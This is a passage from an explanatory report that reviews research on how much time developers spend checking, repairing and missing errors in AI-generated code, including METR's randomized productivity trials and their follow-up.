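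Only 10% to 13% of developers in each group with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with 50% of those with 8 to 15 years and 53% of those with more. By these percentages, 21 of the 29 developers who read every line had at least eight years of experience. Huang and colleagues' model similarly predicts that workers who are bad at spotting errors may find it rational to check less. The groups are small, though, and years of experience are only a rough guide to how well someone can check code.

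Besides running a survey, Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build a small web application in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes and interviewed each one afterward. The developers said checking took up much of the time that AI had saved them in writing code. That agrees with Atlassian's 65% and with Vella and Blincoe's ratings for reviewing, but it is still the developers' impression, because nobody had measured either amount of time.

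### What the answers can't measure

The percentage of developers who are frustrated by nearly right answers doesn't show how much time they lose. Suppose that 66 of the 100 developers at a company are frustrated. The company loses five and a half hours a week if each of them loses 5 minutes, and 132 hours if each loses two hours, but the result of Stack Overflow's question would be 66% in both cases.

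Asking whether something has ever happened is even less informative when the respondents use AI all day. If one accepted answer in 500 hid a bug that later came to light, a developer who accepted ten answers a day would have a 99% chance of encountering at least one such bug in a 250-day working year. At a rate of one in five, the chance would be practically 100%. The near-unanimous result from Bangladesh therefore shows that escaped errors exist, but not whether they are rare or routine. It also covers only the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

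The complaints also lack a baseline. Long before AI, programmers were writing code that was almost right and copying website code that almost fitted their problem. If Stack Overflow had asked the same question about colleagues' code or answers on its own site, many people might have ticked the same boxes. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 66% figure how much of the frustration AI added.

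To report that AI saved ten hours in a week, a developer must guess how long the work would have taken without it. This baseline is the quantity T in the cost model. Suppose the work took 30 hours and the developer believes it would otherwise have taken 40. If the true figure is 32, the saving is two hours instead of ten, so overestimating T by a quarter makes the saving look five times its true size. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomized trial in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

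The guess may also change as developers get used to AI. Someone who has used it every day for two years has few recent memories of working without it, and may start to compare this year's tools with last year's. Reported savings could then shrink even if real savings stayed the same, which is another possible reason for the fall in Atlassian's figures.

Participant selection also affects the results. Vella and Blincoe excluded people who weren't using AI assistants, and Latif and colleagues recruited only regular users. Both studies would miss someone who had given up on AI after too many wrong answers, although that person may have lost more time than anyone who kept using it.

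Stack Overflow's list of frustrations didn't include an option for tools declining to answer or responding "I don't know". Developers could tick "almost right, but not quite" to report a problem with the answers they got, but they couldn't indicate whether they would have preferred no answer.

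## How long does it take to catch and repair one wrong answer?

Researchers have timed people checking AI output at anywhere from a few seconds for an inline suggestion to about 12 minutes in an hour of work with a coding assistant. They know much less about how long repairs take. One study found a repair time of 15 minutes, but only for projects that wouldn't run. People often don't find the fault at all. In two experiments using answers the researchers knew were wrong, programmers missed 39% and 51% of the errors.

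### Checking inline suggestions

For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people from their own organization, mostly experienced programmers. The participants used the August 2022 version of Copilot, which offered inline completions. Each worked on one programming task for up to about 20 minutes while software recorded the screen and logged every suggestion shown and the participant's response. The logged events divided each session into short segments. Right after the session, participants watched their recordings and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as verifying a suggestion, editing it or writing new code.

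The participants did the labelling because a recording doesn't show whether someone staring at the screen is checking a suggestion or planning the next line. But each segment could have only one label, so if a programmer checked a suggestion and then began typing, the whole segment counted as typing.

Verifying Copilot's suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. The average session lasted 12.2 minutes, so verification took about 2.7 minutes. Writing new code took 14% of the session. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and all Copilot-related activity, including waiting and writing prompts, took 51.5%.

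These results are relevant to v, the checking time, but they combine right and wrong suggestions. They also leave out some checking, because the study classed running and debugging code as ordinary programming, even when programmers did it to test a suggestion. The study had no comparison group working without Copilot, so some of the measured time may have replaced thinking the programmers would have done anyway. Eleven of the 21 programmers had never used Copilot before and might have been faster with practice.

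Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, for instance because Copilot was offering a function one line at a time and a single line made little sense alone. Including the later check raised the average verification time for these suggestions from 3 seconds to 15. The programmers later edited 53% of them, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had verified before accepting. A tool that logs only the time until acceptance would leave out most of the time spent checking the suggestions that were edited most often.

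### Checking an agent's work

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) applied a similar method to coding agents. In March 2026, ten experienced developers used Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 67,000 lines. Sessions lasted up to two hours and 15 minutes. This time the researchers labelled the recordings, using 14 categories of activity.

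The developers spent about 19% of their time watching the agent work, based on averaging the study's results for four groups of participants. That would be 26 minutes of a full-length session. But watching an agent isn't necessarily checking its work, and a recording can't show whether the developer is paying attention. Qiao and colleagues deliberately measured watching, reviewing changes, testing and inspecting the running application separately, so their study has no direct equivalent of the 22.4% for inline suggestions.

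The developers could run automated tests at any time, and had to pass the tests for each task before starting the next. One developer, who largely relied on the tests instead of reading the code, passed 112 of the 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, and admitted, "I didn't really look at any files."

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, covered 19 developers using the Cursor editor's agent on 33 issues, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). The developers themselves did more debugging and testing than code writing. They read the agent's changes or explanations after 75% of its responses, even though they had already followed its work live.

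In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud spent an average of 61 minutes on their tasks. They spent 11.7 of those minutes reviewing the AI assistant's responses, more than on any other single activity. They sent 8.4 prompts on average, so reviewing took about 84 seconds per prompt. Sighted programmers may need less time, since they can skim code instead of listening to it.

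None of these studies shows how the same developers would have spent their time without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* allows that comparison with labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks.

*Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) describes a single project that involved ten weeks of work with an agent, including about 65 hours of active time. Of the 317 messages that people sent to the agent, 57 (18%) corrected one of its mistakes, and about 1% involved a mistake by the person. If each correction took as long as the average message, about 12 minutes, the corrections took nearly 12 of the 65 hours. The real total could be quite different, because a person may search for a fault for an hour before writing a one-line correction, or may see it immediately.

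### Getting a broken project to run

*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) reports how long repair itself took. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini). Each prompt asked for a complete small project, such as a web scraper or data analysis script, and a list of every software package it needed. The researchers then installed the listed packages on a clean machine and tried to run each of the 300 projects.

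Of the 300 generated projects, 205 ran without any help. The other 95 (31.7%) needed manual debugging, which took an average of 15 minutes per project. At that rate, a team would spend about eight hours debugging for every 100 projects it generated. The failure rate was 11% for Python and 56% for Java, so if repairs took equally long in both languages, a team would spend 2.7 hours per 100 Python projects and 14 hours per 100 Java projects.

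Vangala and colleagues break the debugging time down as follows:

T_debug = T_understand + n × (T_identify + T_fix) + T_verify

The developer first works out what the code is meant to do, then goes through rounds of finding and fixing a problem, and finally confirms that the program runs. Missing packages typically took two or three rounds. The paper reports only the total time, so it doesn't show whether finding or fixing problems took longer.

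The 15 minutes can't be taken as the time for a successful repair. Sixteen of the 95 projects were too malformed to process, and 14 others ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, to be fully functional. More importantly, the study measured only the work of getting code to run. A project that started but calculated the wrong result would have counted as one of the 205 successes.

Most of the failures, which included missing packages, wrong file paths and malformed configuration files, also appeared as soon as somebody ran the program. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found such low-level faults the easiest to fix. Omitted edge cases were among the hardest to diagnose, and misunderstandings of the request were harder to fix than other bugs. The Indian time-zone fault in the billing example is an omitted edge case, so 15 minutes may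 be a poor guide to such faults. An agent that tested its own project on a clean machine, as the paper recommends, could catch many of the crashes before a developer saw them.

Even so, 15 minutes is a short time to spend repairing a whole project. If the project would have taken two hours to write and 15 minutes of repair makes it usable, the wrong answer still saved 105 minutes (d = −105 in the cost model).

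### Repairs that never work

In the formula, each failed attempt adds another round, with no limit on the number of rounds. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when people don't find the right fix. The researchers asked 25 volunteers to correct nine faulty programs in up to two hours. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 15 had no AI. The groups were assigned at random, but four people who didn't take part had all been assigned to the AI group.

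All participants had AutoProof, a tool that tries to prove mathematically that a program meets its written specification. They could check a proposed fix by clicking a button, so v was small and a wrong fix was unlikely to go unnoticed. This makes the experiment useful for studying d, the time people lose on an answer before they drop it.

The AI group tended to solve fewer tasks. Some of its participants spent "far too much time in a useless direction" on tasks they failed to solve. The model would suggest a plausible fix, AutoProof would reject it, the participant would adjust it or ask again, and AutoProof would reject that too. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues call this a hallucination loop. It was most typical of the two hardest tasks, and nobody with AI solved the hardest one.

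The participants in these loops knew that their current fix was wrong, but not whether the next one would be any better. They sent an average of 3.6 prompts on unsolved tasks and 2.8 on solved ones, so much of the lost time may have gone into trying and adjusting suggestions instead of requesting new ones. One participant received the right fix in a list that also contained several irrelevant changes, tried the suggestions one at a time, and gave up before reaching it.

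The researchers did no detailed statistical analysis because the groups were so small. The programs were in Eiffel, a relatively uncommon language, and the model was far weaker than current ones. Less experienced programmers solved more tasks with AI than without it, although experienced programmers did better on their own.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports a similar experience from later focus groups with students. One student recalled that their group had asked AI for help with Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. They couldn't give the AI all the relevant information, its bad answers built on one another, and they ended up with a bigger problem than the one they started with.

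People may keep trying to repair a wrong answer for too long because they misjudge how much work is left. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) summarizes an early study in which users of Codex, then an OpenAI model for writing code, underestimated the effort needed to fix its faulty code. Suppose a developer always believes that one more five-minute attempt will succeed, and that starting again would take an hour. Another attempt will look worthwhile every time, even after twelve failed attempts have taken as long as starting again would have.

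### How often do people miss the fault?

To measure m, researchers need answers they know are wrong. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming site with the accepted human answers and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. Twelve programmers then read a selection of answers and overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. Participants who preferred a wrong answer said they liked how comprehensive and well written it was.

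The 52% figure is for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and is a poor guide to today's models. It also counts answers with any incorrect information, including errors in the explanation that might never have caused a fault in a program. The 39% figure depends on the readers as well as the model, so it may be less out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

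*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a larger experiment on a narrower task. In it, 86 Python programmers judged AI-generated assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true at a given point, such as that an account balance is never negative. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence would not have helped them choose which judgments to recheck.

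If 80 of 100 assertions are correct and 20 are wrong, a programmer at these rates would accept 59 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The check would reduce the share of errors from 20% to about 15% among accepted assertions, but the programmer would also reject 21 correct ones.

The cost model leaves out right answers that a developer rejects, and the results suggest it should include them. In the earlier example with T = 60 and L = 240, the break-even probability was 54% if one wrong answer in five escaped. With an escape rate of 51%, it rises to 68%. If the developer also rejects 26% of right answers, and each rejection takes the same 80 minutes as dropping a wrong answer, it reaches 79%. This is only an illustration, since judging a single assertion differs from checking a patch with tests and the rest of the program at hand.

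Professional developers seem to do better with patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professionals assessed 189 machine-made patches, with five independent judgments per patch. All five reviewers agreed on 62.4% of the patches. Reviewers who each had a 91% chance of being right would agree about that often if all the patches were equally difficult. The real accuracy could be lower, because reviewers can agree and all be wrong. Automatically generated tests later exposed faults in several patches that people had labelled correct.

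*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) bears on all three quantities. The researchers gave every participant the same AI suggestions, some of them wrong, and a time limit. Besides submitting a correct solution, a participant could end up in one of these ways:

- submitting wrong code without noticing the error, which is an escape (m);
- recognizing the error but running out of time before fixing it, which reflects the time lost after the check (d);
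- running out of time while still checking the suggestions (v).

On one task that involved counting bigrams (pairs of neighboring items), three participants accepted mostly correct suggestions and overlooked a case in which two bigrams were equally common. All three were working without live programming, which displays a program's values as the programmer edits it. The other suggestions gave a different result for that case, so comparing the suggestions' outputs would have revealed a problem.

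Tests can help people choose between AI suggestions, but people can misjudge tests too. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants had to find the correct program among five AI suggestions, and were more likely to succeed with a tool called TiCoder. The tool shows a test, the user says whether a correct program should pass it, and the tool removes the suggestions that don't fit the answer. This is quicker than reading five programs, but a user who answers incorrectly may never see the correct one.

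### Do people check AI code more carefully?

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones between participants.

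The label made participants look at the code for longer. It added 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage and about five seconds (33%) on a six-line passage, but made little difference on very short ones. The distance participants' eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed the same. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the extra time could have lowered m or only raised v.

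*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 447 Microsoft engineers were asked to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether a note with each piece said its author had used AI. This had no detectable effect on the ratings or the number of comments, but engineers rated identical code lower when its author appeared to be a junior colleague.

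The two results are compatible, since people can spend longer on code and still reach the same verdict. The labels also differed. Khojah and colleagues highlighted the supposed AI code on the screen, while Butler and colleagues mentioned AI in a short message beside it and couldn't tell how many engineers noticed it. Butler and colleagues do not report how many planted bugs the engineers found, but some participants left no comments even on the faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

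Both experiments kept the code the same and changed only the label, so they can show how people respond when they believe AI was involved, but not whether AI's faults are harder to find than people's.

### Which quantities are still missing?

| Study | Checking time (v) | Time lost after the check (d) | Escape rate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reading Between the Lines* | 22.4% of the session | Editing only, about 12% of the session | No |
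| Qiao and colleagues | Several separate activities | No | No |
| *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* | 11.7 of 61 minutes | No | No |
| *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* | No | Number of corrections, without times | No |
| Vangala and colleagues | No | 15 minutes, for projects that didn't run | No |
| Huang, Mustafin and colleagues | Small by design | Long on some unsolved tasks | Small by design |
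| Kabir and colleagues | No | No | 39% |
| *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* | No | No | 51% |
| *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* | Whether time ran out | Whether time ran out | Whether wrong code was submitted |
| Khojah and colleagues | Up to 15 seconds more with an AI label | No | No |

Combining the most convenient figure from each column into a single cost would be a mistake, because the checking times come from working sessions in which nobody recorded which answers were wrong, while the escape rates come from short reading tasks. The two also depend on each other, since a developer can usually lower the escape rate by spending more time checking.

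The biggest gap is in data on faults that don't stop the program from running. None of these studies measures how long developers take to find and repair such a fault in an agent's patch, or how long they try before giving up. The session studies also don't separate the time spent checking right answers from the time spent checking wrong ones. The cost model treats the two as equal, but a developer can stop reading a wrong patch after spotting an obvious fault, and has to check a correct one to the end.

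Researchers could fill much of this gap by repeating the live-programming experiment with current agents. They would give developers a mix of patches known to be right or wrong, let them use their normal tests, and record when each developer accepted, repaired or abandoned a patch. They could then measure v, d and m for the same people and tasks.

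## Do randomized trials show AI saving or costing developers time?

Randomized trials have found both time savings and slowdowns. In the early trials, programmers with AI finished small exercises sooner or submitted more changes. In a 2025 trial on real work in large projects, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR, the research organization that ran the 2025 trial, then repeated it with newer tools. The new results suggest that AI saved time, but METR considers the data unreliable because so many developers avoided working without AI.

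None of these trials measured the cost of wrong answers separately. A trial compares average times with and without AI, so its result combines the time saved by right answers with the time wasted by wrong ones. Very different tools can produce the same result. In the earlier example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, each wrong answer wastes 20 minutes after the check, and no errors escape. The work would be 19% slower with a tool that is right 23% of the time and needs 10 minutes of checking per answer, or with one that is right 48% of the time but needs 30 minutes of checking.

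### Trials that found gains

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022. The programmers had to write a toy web server in JavaScript, and a random half could use an early version of Copilot. In each group, 35 people finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a 56% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

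The clock stopped when the code first passed 12 tests, which the programmers could read while they worked. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, so they had no reason to look for faults that the tests didn't cover. The 71 minutes include time lost to wrong suggestions before the tests passed, but not the time it would take to fix errors the tests missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine code quality. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

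Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that developers at Google were about 21% faster with AI after controlling for other factors. They measured time on task, which also leaves out faults that surface later. METR's researchers consider both of these exercises artificial and note that a basic web server probably resembles much of the code AI models were trained on.

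*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work. It combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers in 2022 and 2023. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before the others. Many ignored the offer, so the paper estimated the effect on those who accepted it. Copilot increased the number of pull requests they completed each week by an estimated 26%, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including its very imprecise result would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

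A wrong answer can increase the number of pull requests, which is how Cui and colleagues measure productivity. In the billing example, the fix by hand took one pull request and 80 minutes, while the faulty patch that reached a customer took two pull requests and 370 minutes. By that measure, the second case is twice as productive.

Cui and colleagues also found that Copilot users at Accenture ran 92% more builds (a build turns source code into a program that can run), while the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, from about 51% to 42%. On those averages, failed builds roughly doubled. They suggest that developers may have been accepting suggestions and then building the program to see whether they worked. A failed build at least makes the problem visible, and it often takes little time to fix. At Microsoft the success rate hardly changed, and reviewers approved about 10% more of the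 changes they saw, so the Accenture pattern may not be general.

These percentages can't be averaged into one estimate because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 markers of productivity in research on AI coding assistants, and a single study typically uses five of them.

### Sixteen developers on their own projects

METR designed its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, to avoid using artificial tasks or counting output. It recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

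Each developer listed bugs, features and other jobs that the project needed, split into pieces of up to two hours, and forecast how long each piece would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each piece, with equal odds, to be done with AI allowed or with generative AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models of early 2025. The developers recorded their screens and reported their time, including time spent on corrections requested by a reviewer.

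The developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so splitting one job into several pull requests or producing more lines of code couldn't improve AI's result. Because METR randomized by task, it could also compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR estimated the effect of AI with this formula:

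log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means 19% more time. The equation includes the forecast because the coin tosses happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group (the average forecast without AI was 116 minutes, against 106 for the other group). A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for the forecasts reduces it to 19%.

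The interval around the 19% slowdown runs from +2% to +39%, so the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to very large. METR got similar estimates with other methods. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the times developers reported. Among developers who finished every task they had committed to, it was 21%.

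METR does not claim that AI slowed down most developers, even in early 2025. Its participants knew their code unusually well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done before. It could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

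### How much of the slowdown came from wrong answers?

METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the AI's unreliability, the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and missing information that nobody had written down. Missing information can lead directly to a confidently wrong answer. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, in which older programs depended on it. The model had no access to that information. A patch that removed the line would look like a sensible cleanup to anyone unaware of the dependency.

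Several findings show that the developers often received output they couldn't use as it stood:

- They accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor generated.
- All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.
- 75% said they read every line of it.
- They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it.

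The 44% acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the AI was right. Developers may have rejected working code because it didn't match the project's style, and they often rewrote code they had accepted. After rejecting code, they sometimes tried a new prompt and sometimes gave up. One developer "wasted at least an hour" on a task with AI before reverting all the changes and writing the code by hand.

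The 19% slowdown is what remains after subtracting the time AI saved, so the 9% of time spent checking and cleaning up can't be treated as about half of it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it takes 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing (9% of 119) and 5 of waiting (4%). Those 16 minutes would leave 3 of the extra 19 unexplained even if AI had saved no work. But the developers also spent less time writing code and looking things up when they had AI, so the time added elsewhere must have been more than 19 minutes. Some of it went into writing prompts, and some was idle time, in which the recordings show no activity.

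The recordings are also a small sample. METR labeled 128 of them by hand, then dropped those with technical faults, forbidden AI use or a large mismatch with the reported time. Of the 74 that remained, 44 were from tasks where AI was allowed. In about one in six of those 44, the developer never prompted an AI model.

A bigger problem is that the labels record only what a developer was doing. They don't identify the AI output involved or what became of it. As in Mozannar and colleagues' study, testing the AI's code would count as ordinary testing, and rewriting a feature after giving up on the AI would count as coding. The hour that one developer wasted would be split among prompting, waiting, reviewing and testing. To total the time spent on discarded work, METR would have had to match each stretch of a recording to an AI answer and note whether the developer kept that answer. The 9% therefore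 probably underestimates checking and repair time combined, and it doesn't show how much of that time the developers spent on answers they threw away.

The measured times include at least part of the work of fixing errors that the developer missed but the reviewer caught. After review, developers spent an average of 15 further minutes on tasks done with AI and 9 on tasks done without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The result leaves out the reviewer's own time and any later work caused by faults the reviewer missed. METR considers such faults rare in these projects because their review standards are so high. A team with laxer reviewers might have recorded a smaller slowdown but let more errors through.

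### Why did the developers feel faster?

Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Vella and Blincoe cite this misjudgment of about 40 percentage points. METR also described the trial to outside experts and asked them to predict the result. Their forecasts were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

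In Peng and colleagues' experiment, programmers instead underestimated Copilot's benefit. Those who had used it guessed that it had made them 35% more productive, when it had cut their time by 56%. Those without it watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated how much it would have helped, and their average guess was also 35%. In both trials, people who had just used AI gave much the same estimate as people who hadn't used it yet, so the users may have been reporting what they expected of the tool instead of what happened. Because the error depends on the task and the tool, subtracting 40 percentage points from every reported gain wouldn't correct a survey.

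The developers in METR's trial were free to stop using AI whenever it wasn't helping, so anyone who noticed a slowdown could have avoided most of it. But developers who wrongly believe AI is saving them time have no reason to stop, so the mistake can itself waste time. In the cost model's terms, they overestimate the tool's chance of being right or underestimate the time a wrong answer wastes, so they keep asking even when the chance of a right answer is below the break-even probability.

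The developers may also have liked AI for reasons other than speed. Some said the work took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. One used Twitter while waiting for AI output, which may have been pleasant but still took time.

The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones, and they had some sense of where AI would help most. On tasks where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, AI didn't slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. These subgroups are small, but if the pattern is real, developers could have avoided much of the loss by using AI only on tasks where they expected a large benefit.

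Self-reported gains have since risen. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without it. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would be enough. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

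### The follow-up that began in August 2025

METR (2026) started a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Fifty-seven developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The developers again described each task before METR randomized it.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
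| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither rules out a slowdown. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against reports that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That number comes from 10 people, and METR describes its data as "only very weak evidence" about the size of any improvement.

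Still, if the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a swing as large as the one from +19% to −18% only about one time in 40. Something probably changed, but it could have been the tools, the developers' skill with them, the tasks they submitted or how they counted their time.

METR's main worry is about which tasks and developers were missing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

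A trial can miss time savings if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would save 20% overall, but if the developer submits only the six, the trial measures no saving. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up.

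That argument holds only if AI saves the most time on the tasks people withhold. The developers chose those tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and expectations in the first trial were far too optimistic. A strong preference for AI doesn't prove that it's faster either, since most of the original participants kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down on average.

The follow-up data lend some support to METR's view. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) calculated an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing from the data and that AI would have helped with it about as much as in the most favorable cases observed, which raised the estimate to 20%. The 20%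 figure is a rough upper guess. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger contrast, gave no margins of error, and warned that no calculation can truly correct for tasks nobody observed.

### How long does a task take when an agent does it in the background?

The follow-up had a second problem, which will affect any future study of agents. Some developers started an agent on one task, worked on something else until it finished, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

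Suppose a developer needs 45 minutes to do a task by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes writing the request, works on another job for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task now takes 60 minutes from start to finish, a third longer than by hand, but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, 56% less. Two developers who worked this way could report opposite effects if one counted total time and the other counted only the time they spent on the task.

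A wrong answer widens the gap between elapsed time and attention. If the first patch is faulty and the developer has to repeat the whole cycle, the task takes 120 minutes of elapsed time and 40 minutes of attention. The agent then looks much slower than working by hand when measured by elapsed time, but slightly faster when measured by attention. Neither figure includes the time the developer needs to recall the task after being away from it. Attention is usually the better measure of the time lost to a wrong answer, because the developer can do other work while waiting. Elapsed time matters more when someone is waiting for the fix.

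Screen recordings would help only partly, because they don't show what developers are paying attention to. The first trial's recordings were easier to interpret because developers mostly worked with one assistant at a time.

### What could replace the task-by-task trial?

METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay more, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. It could randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. It could also go back to giving everyone the same tasks. That would be somewhat less realistic, but researchers could prepare hidden tests in advance and count the errors left in the finished code, which is difficult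 when every participant is fixing a different bug in a different project.

The remaining options are questionnaires, automated tests of what agents can do alone, and records of ordinary work, none of which require anyone to give up AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study by Microsoft researchers, uses such records to estimate that engineers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted throughout the four-month study. However, the engineers chose whether to use an agent, and may have used it most in weeks when their work was easier. The researchers say it is still an open question whether the extra pull requests make the software better.

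Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used the amount of code written at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to estimate how much AI increases researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula implies that their total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This treats every line of AI code as equal to a line written before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's central guess is that Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, which lowers the result to 2.1. Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above two, though others at METR disagree. Both calculations also count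 faulty code, and the code written to repair it, as output.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 computer science students fixed tasks in building a web game based on tic-tac-toe and randomly assigned them one of two AI tools. Giving everyone some form of AI avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

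The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on questions about their own code, which they answered without seeing the files. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features to their game using only the chatbot. The agent group's advantage mostly disappeared, and after the researchers adjusted for how well each student's first version worked, the agent group did worse. Students who had pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

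A trial that ended with the first version of the game would have measured only the benefit. The students were adding features, not fixing bugs, and working developers may take more care with code they will have to maintain. But a developer who has to fix an error that was missed earlier in an agent's code may face the same difficulty.

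## Where does the cost appear after code is submitted?

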